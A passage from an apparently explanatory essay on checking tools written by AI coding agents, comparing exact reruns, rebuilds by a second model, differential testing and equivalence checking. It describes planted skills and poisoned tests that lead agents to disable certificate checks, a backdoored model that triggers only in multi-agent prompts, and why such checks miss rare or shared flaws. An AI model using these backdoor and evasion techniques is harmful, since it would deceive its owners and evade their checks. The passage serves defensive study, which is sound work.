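Cryptography can prove, without relying on statistics, that a provider ran the right model, but it is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that the proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days to produce, after about 23 days of preparation.

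### A faithful repeat includes the poison

Suppose the agent copied the flaw in fetch_page from a planted skill. Repeating the run exactly puts that skill back into the context, so the model writes the same bad script and the hashes match. The same thing happened to the builders who all used the same subverted compiler. The match confirms the log, which may help the owner find the planted skill, but it doesn't make the script any safer.

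The owner can learn more by changing the context. If the model writes the flaw in most attempts with a certain skill present and in none without it, that skill is probably the cause. The comparison takes many attempts with different random seeds, since a flaw that appears only occasionally could be absent from a few attempts by chance.

### Comparing behaviour instead of bytes

To check the tool itself, the owner can give its specification to a different model that has seen neither the original tool nor its context, and have that model rebuild it. The two scripts will differ even if both are good, so the owner has to compare their behavior. Differential testing does this by running both scripts on the same inputs and investigating every difference in output. Nobody needs to know the right output in advance, but someone has to decide which script is wrong when the outputs differ.

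The results depend heavily on which inputs are tested. The table shows what a test of fetch_page might find if the second model wrote a secure version.

| Test server | fetch_page | Rebuilt script |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | returns the page | returns the page |
| Valid certificate, missing page | reports an error | reports an error |
| Self-signed certificate | returns the page | refuses to connect |
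| Certificate for another site | returns the page | refuses to connect |

One server with a bad certificate would reveal the flaw, but a thousand ordinary websites would not, because nearly all of them have valid certificates. The tester should also compare which files each program opens and which servers it contacts. The password-stealing skills that Wu and colleagues planted did their stated jobs, so their normal output would have looked fine.

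A clean rebuild would probably have exposed the certificate flaw that Roesner and Kohno planted. The original agents never switched off the certificate check, so even the same model, without the bad tool or instruction, should have written a secure version for comparison. Using a different model matters when the weights are suspect or when the original model tends to produce the flaw on its own.

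The specification can also contain the flaw. If it includes Roesner and Kohno's poisoned tests, every model has to switch off the certificate check to pass them, so the two scripts will agree. The same could happen if the agent writes the specification by describing its finished tool, including that it accepts any certificate. The owner should therefore write the specification, or at least review it, without relying on the tool.

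### Triggers that tests miss

Random tests find common faults much more easily than rare ones. In Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 48 programs written by agents each passed 200 random tests, but 21 of them failed at least one test when the researchers ran a million. A program that fails on 429 inputs in a million still has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.999571^200).

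A deliberate trigger can be far rarer. Suppose a login program accepts a secret second password of eight lower-case letters. About 209 billion passwords are possible, so a million different random guesses would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one. A subverted model can also write bad code only under certain conditions. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write vulnerable code only when its prompt suggested that it was working with other agents, so testing the model on its own would miss the problem.

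Equivalence checking can rule out such triggers by proving that two programs give the same output for every input. A typical checker turns both programs into logical formulas and searches for an input on which they differ. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

Vosti's checker compares two runs of the same routine, one with a request alone and one with that request batched with others. It works back from the output to find which numbers the result depends on, then shows that both runs combine the same numbers in the same order. For the rest of the system, Qin and colleagues needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code. Because the system always uses the same routine, they did not have to prove that two different routines are equivalent, which is harder.

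Two models would usually write the same script differently, and even two good scripts may not behave the same way. For example, one might wait 10 seconds for a slow server and the other 30. The owner would have to specify which differences matter before an equivalence checker could help. Even if the checker then proved that the scripts behave alike, both could have the same flaw.

### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

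Software engineers had long hoped that several teams could write the same program separately and use a majority vote to override individual mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in a 1986 experiment. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random tests. They found that the separately written programs often failed on the same tests.

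Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They paired each of 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program good enough to include. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both had faults. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

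Many of these failures came from the same mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, yet a circle of radius 5 is large enough. Comparing two programs with this mistake would not reveal it.

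The results also give some reason for optimism, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all those written by Codex. Comparing a faulty program with any of those 27 would reveal every failure in the test. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so voting helped less than the drop from 387 to 131 suggests.

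In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a much larger set of tasks, 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

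Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, as do models that share a developer or basic design. An owner who picks the two best models might therefore get fewer errors overall, but the models might share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

### What correlation does to the check

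Suppose each of two models makes an error in 2% of tasks. If p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both make an error on the same task is:

P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.02², or 0.04%. If ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0102, or 1.02%, about 25 times as high. The table gives the expected numbers for 10,000 tools.

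| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First model makes an error | 200 | 200 |
| Second model makes one too | 4 | 102 |
| Only the first model makes an error | 196 | 98 |

If the two models' errors are independent, a good comparison could expose at least 196 of the first model's 200 bad tools. With a correlation of 0.5, that minimum falls to 98. Both models get the other 102 tools wrong, and the comparison could expose those only where the two errors differ. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and Nogueira and colleagues' 44% isn't a correlation of this kind.

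The right figure also depends on where the flaw came from. A model with a clean context has no planted skill to copy, so it is unlikely to reproduce a custom backdoor by chance. It is much more likely to leave out a check that nobody asked for, as the models Shao and colleagues tested often did. If both models write archive tools that accept a file name like ../etc/passwd, the tools will give matching results even when the test includes such a file. The owner therefore still needs tests with a known right answer, such as one that checks that the tool never writes outside a given folder.

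### Which assumptions of diverse double-compiling fail?

Diverse double-compiling avoids much of this uncertainty because a compiler's source determines what its output should be. Neither test of an agent meets all the conditions Wheeler relied on.

| Diverse double-compiling needs | Exact repeat | Rebuild by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Source that settles what the result should do | Holds if the log includes everything the model read | Fails, because a specification leaves many choices open |
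| A second tool with a different origin | Fails, because the same model does the work again | Holds in part, because models share many errors |
| Accurate work by the second tool | Fails if the weights or context are bad | Uncertain, because models make mistakes |
| Honest results that match bit for bit | Holds with repeatable software and matching hardware | Fails, because two good scripts usually differ |

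Adding a second stage, as Wheeler did, wouldn't remove the effect of differences between the two models. Monperrus's experiment, in which an agent rebuilt itself from a specification, shows why. A different model could write a new agent from the same specification, and that agent could then use the original model to write another. But each agent sends the model its own standing instructions and tool descriptions. Two good agents can word these differently, and a small difference in wording can change everything the model writes, so the results would differ even with perfectly repeatable software. Any backdoor in the original model's weights could also come back, because that model did the final writing.

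No one appears to have published an attempt to apply diverse double-compiling to an agent that writes its own tools or scaffold. Roesner and Kohno take their title from Thompson's lecture, but none of the defences they discuss uses a second, independent agent to rebuild the first.

In the nearest proposal, by McDanel, several models write code for the same request. Each model then rates how likely it would have been to write the others' code, token by token, and the system picks the version with the best average rating. If one model has a backdoor, the others should give its code low ratings. McDanel did not test the method, which never runs the code.

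McDanel assumes that the models don't share the same hidden flaw and that the harmful part makes up a fairly large share of the code. The second assumption often fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token in a 200-token script normally gets an "unusualness" score of 0.5. If one harmful token scores 8, the average rises only to 0.5375, and an odd but harmless choice of variable names could raise it more. Switching off a certificate check takes only a line or two, and those lines are common enough in public programs that other models may not score them as unusual at all.
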